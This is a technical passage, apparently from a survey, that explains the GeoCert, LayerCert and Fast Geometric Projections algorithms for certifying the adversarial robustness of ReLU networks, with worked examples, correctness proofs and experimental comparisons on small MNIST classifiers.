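The proof also explains why, for all but exceptional weights, two regions that share a facet differ in the state of only one neuron. Each neuron's inequality then has its own hyperplane, so only one neuron is exactly at zero throughout a facet, and the others have the same state on both sides. GeoCert therefore finds the region across a facet by flipping one entry in the activation pattern. If two neurons had identical weights and biases, both would switch at the same facet, and flipping only one would give a pattern whose region has no interior.

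### The algorithm

GeoCert keeps a record of the polytopes it has opened and a priority queue of facets, from which it always removes the facet nearest to q. Each facet is either a wall, where a neuron switches on or off and the label stays the same, or a decision facet, where q's label ties with another.

1. Run the network on q to get its activation pattern, and derive the inequalities of q's polytope from it. Mark this polytope as opened.
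2. Compute the distance from q to each facet of the polytope, and put the facets in the queue.
3. Remove the nearest facet from the queue.
4. If it is a decision facet, stop. Its distance is the robust radius, and its nearest point to q is a nearest label change.
5. If it is a wall, flip its neuron to get the activation pattern on the other side. If the polytope there is already open, return to step 3.
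6. Otherwise, mark the new polytope as opened, compute its affine formula and inequalities, put its facets in the queue with their distances, and return to step 3.

Jordan and colleagues compare this with Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. The search moves through a graph that links each polytope to its facets, and takes the facets in order of distance. It measures each distance in a straight line from q, rather than adding up distances along a path as Dijkstra's algorithm does.

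*Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) restates GeoCert in a slightly different form. The queue holds activation patterns, each with the distance to the facet through which the search found it. When the algorithm opens a region, it computes the distance to the nearest point there where the label changes, and lowers an upper bound U to that distance if it is smaller. The search stops when the next distance in the queue is at least U. Starting with U = r checks a single radius r, while a large starting value gives the robust radius itself.

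Most of the work goes into the distances. The nearest point of a facet must satisfy that facet's inequality with equality and all the other inequalities of the polytope as well. Write these inequalities as aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ. For facet j, GeoCert solves

minimise ‖v‖ₚ subject to aⱼ·(q + v) = bⱼ and aᵢ·(q + v) ≤ bᵢ for every other i.

For ℓ2 distance, the problem is a quadratic program that minimises the sum of the squares of v's coordinates. For ℓ∞ distance, it becomes a linear program by adding a variable t and the conditions −t ≤ vᵢ ≤ t, then minimising t. The ℓ1 version is also a linear program, but each coordinate has its own limit tᵢ, and the program minimises the sum of these limits. If no v satisfies the conditions, neuron j has no wall on this polytope, and the algorithm treats the distance as infinite.

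Without shortcuts, each newly opened polytope requires one such program for every neuron, plus one for every rival label. Many of these programs correspond to actual facets. Gaines and Bi prove that every linear region has at least as many facets as the smaller of the input dimension and the number of neurons in the first layer. An MNIST network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each therefore has between 20 and 40 facets around every region, before inputs are restricted to valid images.

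### The running example

The search on the example network begins in the middle region, −1 < x₁ < 1. In the table, the lower bound is the smallest distance in the queue after each step, excluding walls that have an open polytope on both sides. The upper bound is the smallest distance to any decision facet found so far.

| Facet removed | Region opened | Facets added, with ℓ2 distance | Lower bound | Upper bound |
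|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | −1 < x₁ < 1 | Wall x₁ = 1 (1); wall x₁ = −1 (1); decision facet x₂ = 4 (4); wall x₂ = −10 (10) | 1 | 4 |
| Wall x₁ = 1 | x₁ > 1 | Decision facet 3x₁ + x₂ = 7 (2.214); wall x₂ = −10 (10.05) | 1 | 2.214 |
| Wall x₁ = −1 | x₁ < −1 | Decision facet 3x₁ + x₂ = 1 (4.123); wall x₂ = −10 (10.05) | 2.214 | 2.214 |
| Decision facet 3x₁ + x₂ = 7 | None | None | 2.214 | 2.214 |

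The first lower bound, 1, is the single-region certificate. The right and left walls are equally far from the origin, and the algorithm takes the right one first. It finds the nearest label change as soon as it opens the right region, but it cannot stop yet, because a nearer one might lie behind the left wall. Opening the left region rules this out. The smallest distance in the queue is then 2.214, which belongs to a decision facet, so the search ends with 2.214 as the exact radius. It never opens the three regions below x₂ = −10.

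In ℓ∞ distance the search follows the same route and ends at a radius of 1.75.

### Why the first decision facet removed is the nearest

GeoCert can order facets by quantities other than distance, and Jordan and colleagues prove it correct for a family of them. They call such a quantity a potential, a function φ that assigns a number φ(y) to every input y in the decision region. The potential of a facet is the smallest value of φ on it. A potential is ray-monotonic if it never decreases along a straight line leading away from q. Distance from q has this property, since multiplying a step from q by t multiplies its length by t.

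The argument assumes a potential that is ray-monotonic and equals distance on the decision boundary. Let y* be a nearest point to q where the label changes, at distance ρ(q). The segment from q to y* stays inside the decision region, because otherwise the label would change at a point closer to q than y* is.

At any stage of the search, the queue may already contain a decision facet containing y*. If it does not, the segment leaves the opened polytopes at some point z on the way to y*. The polytopes form a complex, so z lies on a facet with an opened polytope on only one side, and the queue contains every such facet. The potential of this facet is at most φ(z), and ray monotonicity gives φ(z) ≤ φ(y*) = ρ(q). In both cases, the smallest potential in the queue is at most ρ(q).

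No decision facet has a potential below ρ(q), because no label change is nearer than that. When a decision facet comes to the front of the queue, its potential is both at most and at least ρ(q), so it equals the robust radius.

The original proof instead shows by induction that the potentials of the removed facets never decrease. The argument above also shows why a user can stop the search early, because the smallest potential in the queue is a certificate at every stage.

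### Avoiding unnecessary programs

With distance as the potential, GeoCert has to explore every polytope that extends into the interior of the ball of radius ρ(q), but it does not have to solve a program for every neuron in each one. Any known label change at distance U lets the algorithm ignore everything farther than U.

This helps in two ways. First, the algorithm can quickly rule out hyperplanes that are too far away to matter. It encloses the remaining search space in a box and computes the largest and smallest values of a·x in it, which requires only one pass over the coordinates. If b lies outside that range, the hyperplane a·x = b and any facet on it do not intersect the box. Second, the algorithm can identify stable neurons. If bounds on a neuron's value show that it cannot switch anywhere in the remaining space, it has no walls there.

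In the running example, the label change at (0, 4) gives U = 4 and a box from −4 to 4 in each coordinate. Inside this box, the first neuron's value, x₂ + 10, is between 6 and 14, so the neuron is always on. GeoCert can therefore drop the wall x₂ = −10 from all three upper regions without solving a program. After it opens the right region, U falls to 2.214. The quick test still cannot eliminate the decision facet of the left region, because the line 3x₁ + x₂ = 1 crosses the smaller box in the middle region, so GeoCert has to solve a program for that facet.

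Jordan and colleagues set the initial value of U with a fast gradient-based attack. It starts from many random points near q and follows the gradient from each for a set number of steps. For every point that ends up with another label, it bisects the line back to q to find where the label changes, which takes only forward passes. The result need not be the nearest label change, since U only limits the search and the algorithm lowers it whenever it finds a closer decision facet.

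### The Lipschitz potential

Distance takes no account of the margin. Where the margin is still large, a label change cannot be close, provided there is a limit to how fast the margin can fall. A Lipschitz constant is such a limit. If g_s = f_c − f_s is the margin of q's label over a rival s, then L_s is a Lipschitz constant for it if

|g_s(x) − g_s(y)| ≤ L_s ‖x − y‖ₚ

for all x and y in the space under search. A tie with s is therefore at least g_s(y)/L_s away from y. Jordan and colleagues add this minimum remaining distance to the distance already covered:

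φ(y) = ‖y − q‖ₚ + min over s ≠ c of g_s(y)/L_s.

Any route from q through y to a label change is at least φ(y) long. The A* route-planning algorithm orders its search the same way, by adding the distance travelled to a lower bound on the distance left.

This potential meets both conditions of the correctness proof. A step of length h directly away from q increases the first term by h. Each margin can fall by at most L_s·h, so the second term falls by at most h and the potential cannot decrease. On the decision boundary, one of the margins is zero, so the potential equals the distance from q. At q, the distance is zero and the potential is the smallest g_s(q)/L_s, so GeoCert has a useful lower bound before it crosses any wall.

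The constants come from Fast-Lip, an incomplete verifier by Weng and colleagues. It certifies the smaller of g_s(q)/L_s and ε, so L_s only has to be valid within ε of q. Fast-Lip first sorts the neurons into those that are always on, always off or uncertain within this distance. It then bounds the margin's slope along each input coordinate separately. Always-on neurons contribute a fixed amount, and for uncertain neurons Fast-Lip uses whichever on/off states make the slope steepest. The dual norm of these slope bounds is the bound on L_s. In deeper networks, the calculation repeats layer by layer. Jordan and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much computation as eight forward passes through the network.

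The bound is loose because Fast-Lip may combine states that never occur together. In the running example with ε = 4, the second and third neurons are both uncertain, and each adds −3 to the slope along x₁ when it is on. Fast-Lip counts both and gets a slope of magnitude 6, although no input switches both neurons on. With a slope of 1 along x₂, its constant is √37 ≈ 6.08, whereas the steepest slope that occurs is √10 ≈ 3.16. The table shows how each constant affects the starting bound and the first four facets.

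| | Distance | Potential with L = √10 | Potential with L = √37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (0, 0) | 0 | 1.265 | 0.658 |
| Wall x₁ = 1 | 1 | 2.214 | 1.644 |
| Wall x₁ = −1 | 1 | 2.214 | 1.644 |
| Decision facet x₂ = 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wall x₂ = −10 | 10 | 14.427 | 12.302 |

With the constant √10, the lower bound starts at 4/√10 ≈ 1.265. On the right wall, the potential is smallest at (1, 1/3). This point is 1.054 from the origin, and its margin adds 3.667/√10 ≈ 1.160, for a total of 7/√10 ≈ 2.214. The potential of the first facet in the queue therefore equals the robust radius. They are equal because (1, 1/3) lies on the straight line from the origin to the nearest label change at (2.1, 0.7), and beyond the wall the margin falls along that line at the maximum rate.

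The left wall has the same potential because the margin at the corresponding point is the same. If the algorithm opens the right region first and settles ties in favour of decision facets, it stops after two regions instead of three. With the constant √37, both walls have potentials below the radius, so the algorithm has to open all three regions.

The potential requires more computation per facet when there are many labels. The minimum over rival labels is not a convex function, as Lim and colleagues also point out, so a single convex program cannot minimise it. GeoCert solves one program for each rival and keeps the smallest result, which means nine programs per facet when classifying the ten digits. Jordan and colleagues suggest a variant that assigns one potential to a whole polytope instead of one to each facet. For a polytope with m possible facets, this variant needs m simple feasibility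 checks and nine optimisations instead of 9m optimisations.

The number of regions that GeoCert opened with each potential was averaged over 50 MNIST images. The 70-neuron network has hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10 neurons, and the 40-neuron network has two hidden layers of 20.

| Task | Network | Regions opened, distance | Regions opened, Lipschitz potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 only | 70 neurons | 5.1 | 4.2 |
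| Digits 1 and 7 only | 40 neurons | 25.6 | 15.3 |
| All ten digits | 70 neurons | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| All ten digits | 40 neurons | 90.3 | 27.5 |

The saving ranges from 18% to 70% and is largest where the search is longest. It overstates the speedup on the ten-digit task, where each facet can require nine programs. The paper gives no times for this comparison.

### Time to the exact radius

The main experiment used the two networks that distinguish a 1 from a 7. Training included a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with Fast-Lip and with the mixed-integer verifier from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, and let the two exact methods run until they finished. The preprint gives averages over 128 images, and the published paper over 1,000.

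| Network and distance | Images | Fast-Lip bound | Exact radius | GeoCert time | MIP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 neurons, ℓ∞ | 128 | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 70 neurons, ℓ∞ | 1,000 | 0.092 | 0.175 | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 40 neurons, ℓ∞ | 128 | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 40 neurons, ℓ∞ | 1,000 | 0.116 | 0.190 | 4.9 s | 0.8 s |
| 70 neurons, ℓ2 | 128 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
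| 70 neurons, ℓ2 | 1,000 | 0.905 | 1.414 | 2.8 s | 2.0 s |
| 40 neurons, ℓ2 | 128 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |
| 40 neurons, ℓ2 | 1,000 | 1.124 | 1.533 | 7.0 s | 4.5 s |

GeoCert and MIP agree on every average radius, as expected, because both methods are exact. MIP was faster in all eight comparisons, by a factor of 1.2 to 6.2. Fast-Lip took about a hundredth of a second, and in the published results its bounds were 53% to 73% of the exact radius.

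The two versions differ most in the last pair of rows, where GeoCert's average time fell from 21.9 to 7.0 seconds. The reason is hard to determine without medians or ranges. A few very slow images can dominate an average over 128 images, and the code may also have improved.

GeoCert was slower on the 40-neuron network than on the 70-neuron one, apparently because it opened three to five times as many regions (see the counts above). The 70-neuron network first reduces the image to ten numbers, which probably limits how finely it can divide the input space.

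These were very easy cases for a region search. For the 70-neuron network, Jordan and colleagues expanded an ℓ∞ ball around several images until it covered every valid image. They reported a maximum of 73 regions, far fewer than the 2⁷⁰ conceivable activation patterns of 70 neurons. With so few regions, an algorithm could find the exact radius by checking all of them in any order, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well nearest-first search works when there are too many regions to list.

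Exact radii can also be compared with the distances of adversarial examples found by attacks. On average, the nearest label change found by GeoCert was 31.6% closer to the input than the adversarial example from the Carlini–Wagner attack.

### Lower bounds after five minutes

Jordan and colleagues argue that GeoCert is most useful when there is too little time for an exact answer. To test this, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons on the same two digits and allowed 300 seconds per image, which was not enough for GeoCert or MIP to finish. They report the ℓ2 lower bounds for five randomly chosen images.

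| Image | MIP bound | Fast-Lip bound | GeoCert bound | GeoCert's gain over Fast-Lip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.782 | 2.251 | 26% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.319 | 1.356 | 3% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.501 | 1.620 | 8% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.975 | 2.499 | 27% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.871 | 2.402 | 28% |

GeoCert has the highest bound for every image. In five minutes, its search improved on Fast-Lip's bounds, its starting point, by 3% to 28%.

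The comparison with MIP is much weaker evidence. The MIP verifier tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and the table gives the largest one it proved. A result of 2.0 therefore means that it proved 2 but not 4, and it might have been able to prove 2.5 or 3 in the same time. Rounding GeoCert's bounds down to the same radii gives 2, 1, 1, 2 and 2, which are exactly the MIP results, so the table doesn't show whether GeoCert is better than, equal to or worse than MIP.

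The doubling grid followed the MIP verifier's published code, but the method does not require it, and bisection between 2 and 4 would have given more precise answers. The MIP paper also describes a formulation that minimises the distance to a label change directly, without a fixed radius. Branch-and-bound solvers keep a proven lower bound on the minimum while they run, so this formulation would also produce a steadily improving certificate. Jordan and colleagues list such a sequence of bounds as an advantage of GeoCert over earlier exact methods. GeoCert does have this advantage over the usual procedure, which starts again for each new radius, but they did not test the direct formulation, so it is unknown how its bounds would have compared after 300 seconds.

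### Reviews and the question of scale

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper by Jordan and colleagues, published the paper's three reviews. One reviewer rated its originality high but its significance low, because the experiments did not show that the approach was tractable for deep networks. Another thought the method could lead to further geometric techniques but found 128 images too few for reliable conclusions. This reviewer also objected that all the tests used one type of network with standard training, although a verifier's speed often depends heavily on how the network was trained. The same reviewer asked how GeoCert compared with stronger incomplete verifiers based on linear or semidefinite programming.

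The published version addresses some of these criticisms. It uses 1,000 images and explains the graph search at greater length, with a diagram that one reviewer had suggested. It still doesn't test networks trained for robustness or compare GeoCert with stronger incomplete verifiers. Networks trained with the method of Croce and colleagues would have been an obvious choice to test, since their larger linear regions should leave GeoCert with fewer boundaries to cross. According to the conference's summary of the discussion, reviewers still disagreed about practical performance, but a majority favoured the paper by Jordan and colleagues.

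The doubts about scale were reasonable, because the largest network in these experiments had 70 hidden neurons, while the MIP verifier had already handled convolutional networks with more than 100,000. Most neurons in those networks were stable within the small ℓ∞ distances tested, so the real gap was smaller than the difference in neuron counts, but GeoCert had no comparable result. In their conclusion, Jordan and colleagues accept that MIP is typically faster at finding the exact radius, and they call scaling to larger networks important future work.

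## LayerCert: searching one network layer at a time

GeoCert treats the linear regions as a general polyhedral complex and does not use the order in which the layers create them. Lim and colleagues designed LayerCert to use that order by fixing the states of the first-layer neurons, then those of the second layer, and so on. LayerCert finds the same robust radius as GeoCert and explores the linear regions in the same order of distance, but it solves fewer and smaller convex programs.

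### A tree of regions

The first layer cuts the input space along whole hyperplanes, which form a hyperplane arrangement. The second layer cuts each resulting piece along hyperplanes too, but these hyperplanes differ from piece to piece. The result is a nested hyperplane arrangement, with a new arrangement inside every piece of the previous one.

A partial pattern lists the on/off states of the neurons in the first k layers, and its partial region is the set of inputs that share those states. Adding the states of layer k + 1 divides a parent region into child regions. Children of the same parent are siblings, and neighbouring siblings differ in the state of one neuron in layer k + 1. A region is a linear region of the network only when its pattern covers every layer.

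An example from Lim and colleagues uses a network with two inputs, two first-layer neurons and one second-layer neuron. Before ReLU, the first-layer neurons have the values x₁ and x₂, and the second-layer neuron has the value ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1. Label A always scores 10, and label B's score is the output of the second-layer neuron. The query point is q = (−1, −1.25), where A wins 10 to 0.

The first layer divides the plane into its four quadrants. In the lower left quadrant, both first-layer neurons are off and the second-layer neuron has a constant value of −1, so this parent has one child. In the lower right quadrant, that neuron's value is x₁ − 1, which splits the quadrant along x₁ = 1. The upper left quadrant splits along x₂ = 1 and the upper right along x₁ + x₂ = 1. The tree therefore has four parents and seven linear regions.

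### LayerCert-Basic

The basic algorithm keeps a priority queue and an upper bound U on the robust radius. Each queue entry holds a pattern, the distance from q to that pattern's region, and the point in the region nearest to q.

1. Find the states of the first-layer neurons at q, mark this partial pattern as seen and put it in the queue at distance 0.
2. Remove the nearest pattern from the queue. If its distance is at least U, stop and return U.
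3. If the pattern covers every layer, find the nearest label change in its linear region, and lower U if that is closer.
4. If the pattern covers only some layers, evaluate the next layer at the stored nearest point. This gives the child that contains the point. Put the child in the queue at the same distance.
5. In either case, take each unseen sibling that differs in one neuron of the newest layer. Solve a program for the distance to the shared wall, put the sibling in the queue and mark it as seen. Return to step 2.

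LayerCert's queue contains partial patterns as well as linear regions, while GeoCert's contains only linear regions. In the example, LayerCert handles eleven patterns (four quadrants and seven linear regions) and GeoCert handles seven. The extra patterns add little work, because step 4 requires only a layer evaluation. Solving the programs takes most of the time, and LayerCert solves six instead of GeoCert's nine.

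| Linear region | Distance from q | Wall distances GeoCert computes | Wall distances LayerCert computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | 0 | None | None |
| Lower right, x₁ < 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper left, x₂ < 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Upper right, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | 1.601 | 1.601 (twice) | 1.601 |
| Lower right, x₁ > 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Upper left, x₂ > 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Upper right, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2.298 | 2.298, 2.358, 2.462 | 2.298 |

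Both methods open all seven regions, because the nearest label change is at (5.625, 5.375), a distance of 9.369.

The last row shows why GeoCert needs several distances for one region. It can enter the outer part of the upper right quadrant from three neighbours, and only one of the three walls contains the region's nearest point. For siblings, one distance is enough, because the wall between two neighbouring siblings always contains a nearest point of the farther one. The two siblings satisfy the same inequalities except for one neuron, so together they form a convex set. The straight line from the farther sibling's nearest point to the nearer sibling's nearest point therefore crosses the shared wall. Because distance is convex, the crossing point is no farther from q than the farther sibling's nearest point.

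Lim and colleagues also prove that LayerCert-Basic opens linear regions in order of distance and therefore returns the exact radius. Within any parent, every other child can be reached from the child nearest to q through a chain of neighbouring siblings whose distances never decrease, so the search cannot miss a near region. The proof requires the priority to be a convex distance function, which excludes GeoCert's Lipschitz potential.

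### Matching each program to one of GeoCert's

The main theorem is that each convex program LayerCert-Basic solves can be matched to a different GeoCert program that has all the same constraints and possibly more. LayerCert therefore never solves more programs than GeoCert.

The theorem compares LayerCert with GeoCert ordered by the same convex distance. It assumes that no linear region is exactly as far from q as the nearest label change, because the two methods could break such a tie differently and open different regions. It also requires both methods to include every neuron inequality in their programs. In a second version of the theorem, both methods may drop inequalities whose hyperplanes lie farther away than U, provided they open the linear regions in the same order.

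The proof assigns programs neuron by neuron. For each linear region, GeoCert has one program per hidden neuron. LayerCert divides these programs among the region and its ancestors, handling each layer's neurons at that layer's level. It opens no ancestor unnecessarily, because each one has a child at the same distance that the search will also open.

LayerCert saves computation in three ways. It computes one distance per pattern, while GeoCert may reach the same region through several walls. Programs near the top of the tree have fewer constraints because they leave out all later layers. And LayerCert compares only siblings, so linear regions with a common ancestor share that ancestor's programs. In a network with three layers of 20 neurons, GeoCert considers up to 60 walls for each linear region, and each program has about 60 constraints. LayerCert considers 20 walls per linear region, and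 its first-layer programs have about 20 constraints.

Lim and colleagues isolated the first source by testing a variant that allows repeated distance calculations. On the network with three layers of 20, GeoCert solved an average of 3,298 programs, the variant 1,988 and LayerCert-Basic 1,618. The tree itself accounted for most of the reduction on both this network and one with five layers of 20. Avoiding repeats accounted for about a fifth of the reduction on the first network and only 4% on the second.

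### Discarding a parent with all its children

The tree also lets LayerCert rule out many linear regions at once. Before it puts a child in the queue, the full algorithm checks whether the parent could contain a label change within distance U of q. It uses interval arithmetic, as in certified training with interval bounds, to compute a lower bound on the margin. Neurons that the partial pattern fixes as off contribute exactly zero, which tightens the bounds in all later layers. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the parent contains no label change within U, and LayerCert skips all its descendants. It still examines the parent's siblings, because the search may have to pass through a discarded region to reach them.

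If U = 10 in the two-layer example, x₁ is at most 9 and x₂ at most 8.75 within that distance of q. In the lower right quadrant the second neuron is off, so B's score is at most 9 − 1 = 8, below A's score of 10. B's score is at most 7.75 in the upper left quadrant and zero in the lower left. LayerCert can discard all three quadrants, which contain five of the seven linear regions. In the upper right quadrant the limit is 9 + 8.75 − 1 = 16.75, so LayerCert has to search the two regions there. Without fixing the neurons' states, the limit would be 16.75 everywhere and the check couldn't rule out any regions.

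### Starting from a half-space

The second addition uses CROWN, a fast incomplete verifier introduced by Zhang, Weng and colleagues in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below. If a neuron's value y lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the upper line is u(y − l)/(u − l). The lower line is y when u ≥ |l| and zero otherwise, a choice that leaves the smaller gap.

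CROWN then works backwards from the margin, replacing each neuron that increases the margin with its lower line and each neuron that decreases it with its upper line. This gives an affine lower bound on the margin in terms of the previous layer. Repeating the step back to the input gives an affine function h(x) that never exceeds the margin within distance U of q. Zhang and colleagues computed certificates this way in about a minute on one processor core for networks with more than 10,000 neurons.

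A label change requires a margin of zero, so it can occur only in the half-space where h(x) ≤ 0. LayerCert starts at the projection of q onto this half-space and ignores every wall outside it. The distance from q to this starting point is already a certificate, much like the one from the polyhedral envelope of Liu and colleagues.

The running example with three neurons shows the effect. To check a radius of 2.5 around the origin, CROWN gives the bound

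g ≥ 1.75 − 0.9x₁ − x₂.

The half-space where this is zero or less begins 1.301 from the origin, so the search starts there instead of at 0. Within the half-space, the nearest point on the right wall is 1.312 from the origin, and the nearest on the left wall is 2.83 away, beyond the radius under test. LayerCert therefore opens the right region, finds the label change at 2.214 and stops after two regions, whereas GeoCert ordered by distance opened three.

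Lim and colleagues describe both additions for a single rival label, which was enough for their experiments with two digits. They point out that a tighter relaxation would give a smaller starting set, but its more complicated description would make every later program slower. They also propose recomputing the set for each partial region, but leave testing that version to future work.

### Twelve small networks

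The experiments used 100 MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, and twelve fully connected networks with two to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. Each run used one processor core and had at most 1,800 seconds per image, ending early if the method found the exact ℓ∞ radius or proved that it was at least 0.3. Lim and colleagues replaced the commercial solver in GeoCert's code with open-source ones, so the times are not comparable with those in the original GeoCert paper.

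The table gives the average number of linear programs per image, followed by the average time. "Full LayerCert" uses both additions.

| Hidden layers | GeoCert, distance | GeoCert, Lipschitz | LayerCert-Basic | Full LayerCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 10 | 48.8; 3.7 s | 39.4; 4.2 s | 28.4; 1.6 s | 25.4; 1.4 s |
| 2 of 20 | 488.0; 22.9 s | 183.4; 11.1 s | 227.7; 8.6 s | 116.7; 5.8 s |
| 3 of 20 | 3,297.7; 212.3 s | 1,055.0; 90.2 s | 1,617.8; 62.5 s | 613.0; 22.6 s |
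| 4 of 20 | 275.2; 26.5 s | 154.7; 18.4 s | 111.8; 5.6 s | 67.2; 2.8 s |
| 5 of 20 | 82.0; 9.5 s | 61.3; 8.8 s | 44.0; 3.4 s | 29.9; 2.1 s |
| 2 of 30 | 92.0; 6.5 s | 55.1; 4.9 s | 45.9; 2.3 s | 39.1; 1.9 s |
| 3 of 30 | 867.4; 88.9 s | 253.5; 41.9 s | 440.4; 25.5 s | 184.2; 9.7 s |
| 4 of 30 | 18.0; 1.5 s | 16.4; 1.6 s | 12.1; 0.7 s | 10.5; 0.6 s |
| 5 of 30 | 392.7; 96.1 s | 216.2; 70.5 s | 176.7; 22.0 s | 117.0; 13.8 s |
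| 2 of 50 | 1,739.7; 252.8 s | 506.9; 117.7 s | 1,620.0; 111.6 s | 378.3; 24.2 s |
| 3 of 50 | 1,567.1; 410.5 s | 923.8; 316.7 s | 3,131.7; 239.8 s | 1,843.9; 128.0 s |
| 4 of 50 | 814.8; 336.0 s | 510.0; 269.4 s | 826.3; 99.6 s | 422.2; 53.8 s |

Full LayerCert was 1.9 to 6.5 times faster than GeoCert with the Lipschitz potential and 2.6 to 10.4 times faster than GeoCert with plain distance. LayerCert-Basic was faster than both versions of GeoCert on every network, although GeoCert with the Lipschitz potential solved fewer programs on six of them.

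On the network with three layers of 50, every method ran out of time on at least one image. A faster method solves more programs before the time limit, which explains why LayerCert-Basic appears to solve twice as many as GeoCert on this network, contrary to the theorem. Each unfinished run counts as 1,800 seconds, which underestimates its true time. A single timeout adds 18 seconds to an average over 100 images, so a method with an average below 18 seconds finished every run.

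With five layers of 20 neurons, LayerCert-Basic solved 46% fewer programs than GeoCert with plain distance and took 65% less time. Smaller programs would make time fall by more than the number of programs, though differences between the two implementations may also contribute.

Most of the gain from the two additions came from CROWN. With three layers of 30, the half-space alone cut the count from 440 to 184, and adding interval arithmetic did not reduce it further. Interval arithmetic helped more in some deeper networks, where a discarded parent has more descendants. With four layers of 20, adding it to CROWN lowered the count from 74 to 67. The half-space does not seem to depend on the tree, so GeoCert could probably use it too, but Lim and colleagues did not test that combination. The comparison between LayerCert-Basic and GeoCert with plain distance is therefore the better measure of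 the tree's contribution.

With ℓ2 distance and a radius limit of 3, full LayerCert solved 17% to 57% fewer programs than GeoCert with the Lipschitz potential. The ℓ2 times are less reliable, because the main solvers often failed and the code fell back on a much slower one.

Network size did not predict difficulty well. GeoCert with plain distance had to solve 3,298 programs for a network with 60 neurons in three layers, but only 18 for one with 120 neurons in four. The experiment used only one network of each size, so it does not show how much of the difference comes from the architecture and how much from the particular weights.

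### Larger networks and missing comparisons

Lim and colleagues also tried networks with 160 to 300 hidden neurons, and examined ten cases in which no method finished within 1,800 seconds. The tree therefore did not solve the problem of too many regions.

Dividing the tree among several processors can allow a search to cover more regions. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) does this to list every linear region in a bounded domain. Each parent's descendants form a separate subtree, so parallel workers need no shared record of the regions they have visited. On a 64-core machine, the program listed the 39,835 regions of a network with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons in 8 seconds, while two other tools took 350 and 1,212 seconds. It listed 6.4 million regions of a network with eight inputs in under 16 minutes. These networks have far fewer inputs than an image classifier.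 LayerCert's nearest-first search is also harder to divide among processors than listing regions in any order, because it relies on a shared queue.

Lim and colleagues left a detailed comparison with branch and bound to future work, so their results do not establish whether LayerCert is faster than MIP. The GeoCert experiments allow a rough guess for two networks. In ℓ∞ distance, Jordan and colleagues found MIP 1.4 to 1.9 times faster than GeoCert on the 70-neuron network and about six times faster on the 40-neuron one. On networks of the same designs, full LayerCert was 2.7 and 3.9 times faster, respectively, than GeoCert with plain distance. If these ratios held under the same conditions, LayerCert would be faster than MIP on the 70-neuron network and slower on the 40-neuron one, but the solvers, hardware and stopping rules differed too much to rely on this.

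## Fast Geometric Projections: replacing optimisation with distance formulas

LayerCert solves fewer convex programs than GeoCert, but solving them still takes most of its running time. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Leino and colleagues, 2020) eliminates these programs. Its method, FGP, measures the distance from the input to the whole hyperplane that contains a facet, instead of to the facet itself. A short formula gives this distance, so FGP is usually far faster than GeoCert, but it sometimes has to answer "unknown".

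Lim and colleagues note that a geometric verifier's running time is at most a constant times the number of linear regions times the time needed to solve one convex program. FGP nearly eliminates the time spent on each program, but it can search more regions.

### The algorithm

FGP takes an input q and a fixed radius ε. It keeps a queue of hyperplanes and a record of the activation patterns it has opened.

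1. Find q's activation pattern and compute the hyperplanes of its region, one for each hidden neuron and one for each rival label. Put those within ε of q in the queue and ignore the rest.
2. If the queue is empty, answer "robust". Otherwise, remove a hyperplane from it.
3. If the hyperplane belongs to a neuron, flip that neuron. If the resulting pattern is new, compute its hyperplanes and put those within ε of q in the queue. Return to step 2.
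4. If the hyperplane is a decision hyperplane, project q onto it and run the network on the projection. If the label there differs from q's or ties with another, answer "not robust". If the label is the same, answer "unknown".

The ℓ2 distance from q to the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 is |w·q + b| / ‖w‖₂, which takes little more than one dot product to compute. GeoCert would instead solve a quadratic program with an inequality for every neuron. FGP computes w by back-propagation with each neuron fixed on or off as the activation pattern specifies, and b by a forward pass on the zero vector with the neurons fixed in the same way. Neither step needs an input that lies in the region.

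These are ordinary neural-network operations, which a graphics processor (GPU) can carry out for many regions at once. A fixed-radius search doesn't depend on the order of the queue, so FGP can process hyperplanes in batches. The documentation for *fast-geometric-projections*, the tool Fromherz, Leino and colleagues released, recommends batches of 10 to 100 for medium and large problems, and warns that batching uses a lot of memory on very large networks.

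### Why the answer "robust" is reliable

A facet is part of its hyperplane, so the nearest point of the hyperplane is never farther from q than the nearest point of the facet. FGP can therefore underestimate the distance to a facet but never overestimate it. As a result, it may cross some facets unnecessarily, but it won't skip any that it has to cross.

The proof that Fromherz and colleagues give turns this into a path argument. Suppose FGP answers "robust" although some input p within ε of q has another label. The straight line from q to p stays within ε of q and passes through a sequence of linear regions. The regions are convex, so the line enters each one at most once and the sequence is finite. (If the line runs through a corner where several neurons switch at once, a slightly different p avoids the corner.)

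Wherever the line passes from one region to the next, it crosses their shared wall at a point within ε of q, so the wall's hyperplane is also within ε of q. Once FGP has opened the region on q's side, it adds this hyperplane to the queue and later opens the region on the far side. FGP starts in the region containing q, so by induction it opens every region along the line.

The label changes somewhere on the line, and at that point the line meets a decision hyperplane of one of the opened regions. This hyperplane is also within ε of q, so FGP must have checked it and returned "not robust" or "unknown", which contradicts the result "robust".

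The answer "not robust" needs no such argument, because running the network on the projection produces another label or a tie. The projection can be a genuine adversarial example even if it lies outside the region whose hyperplane produced it.

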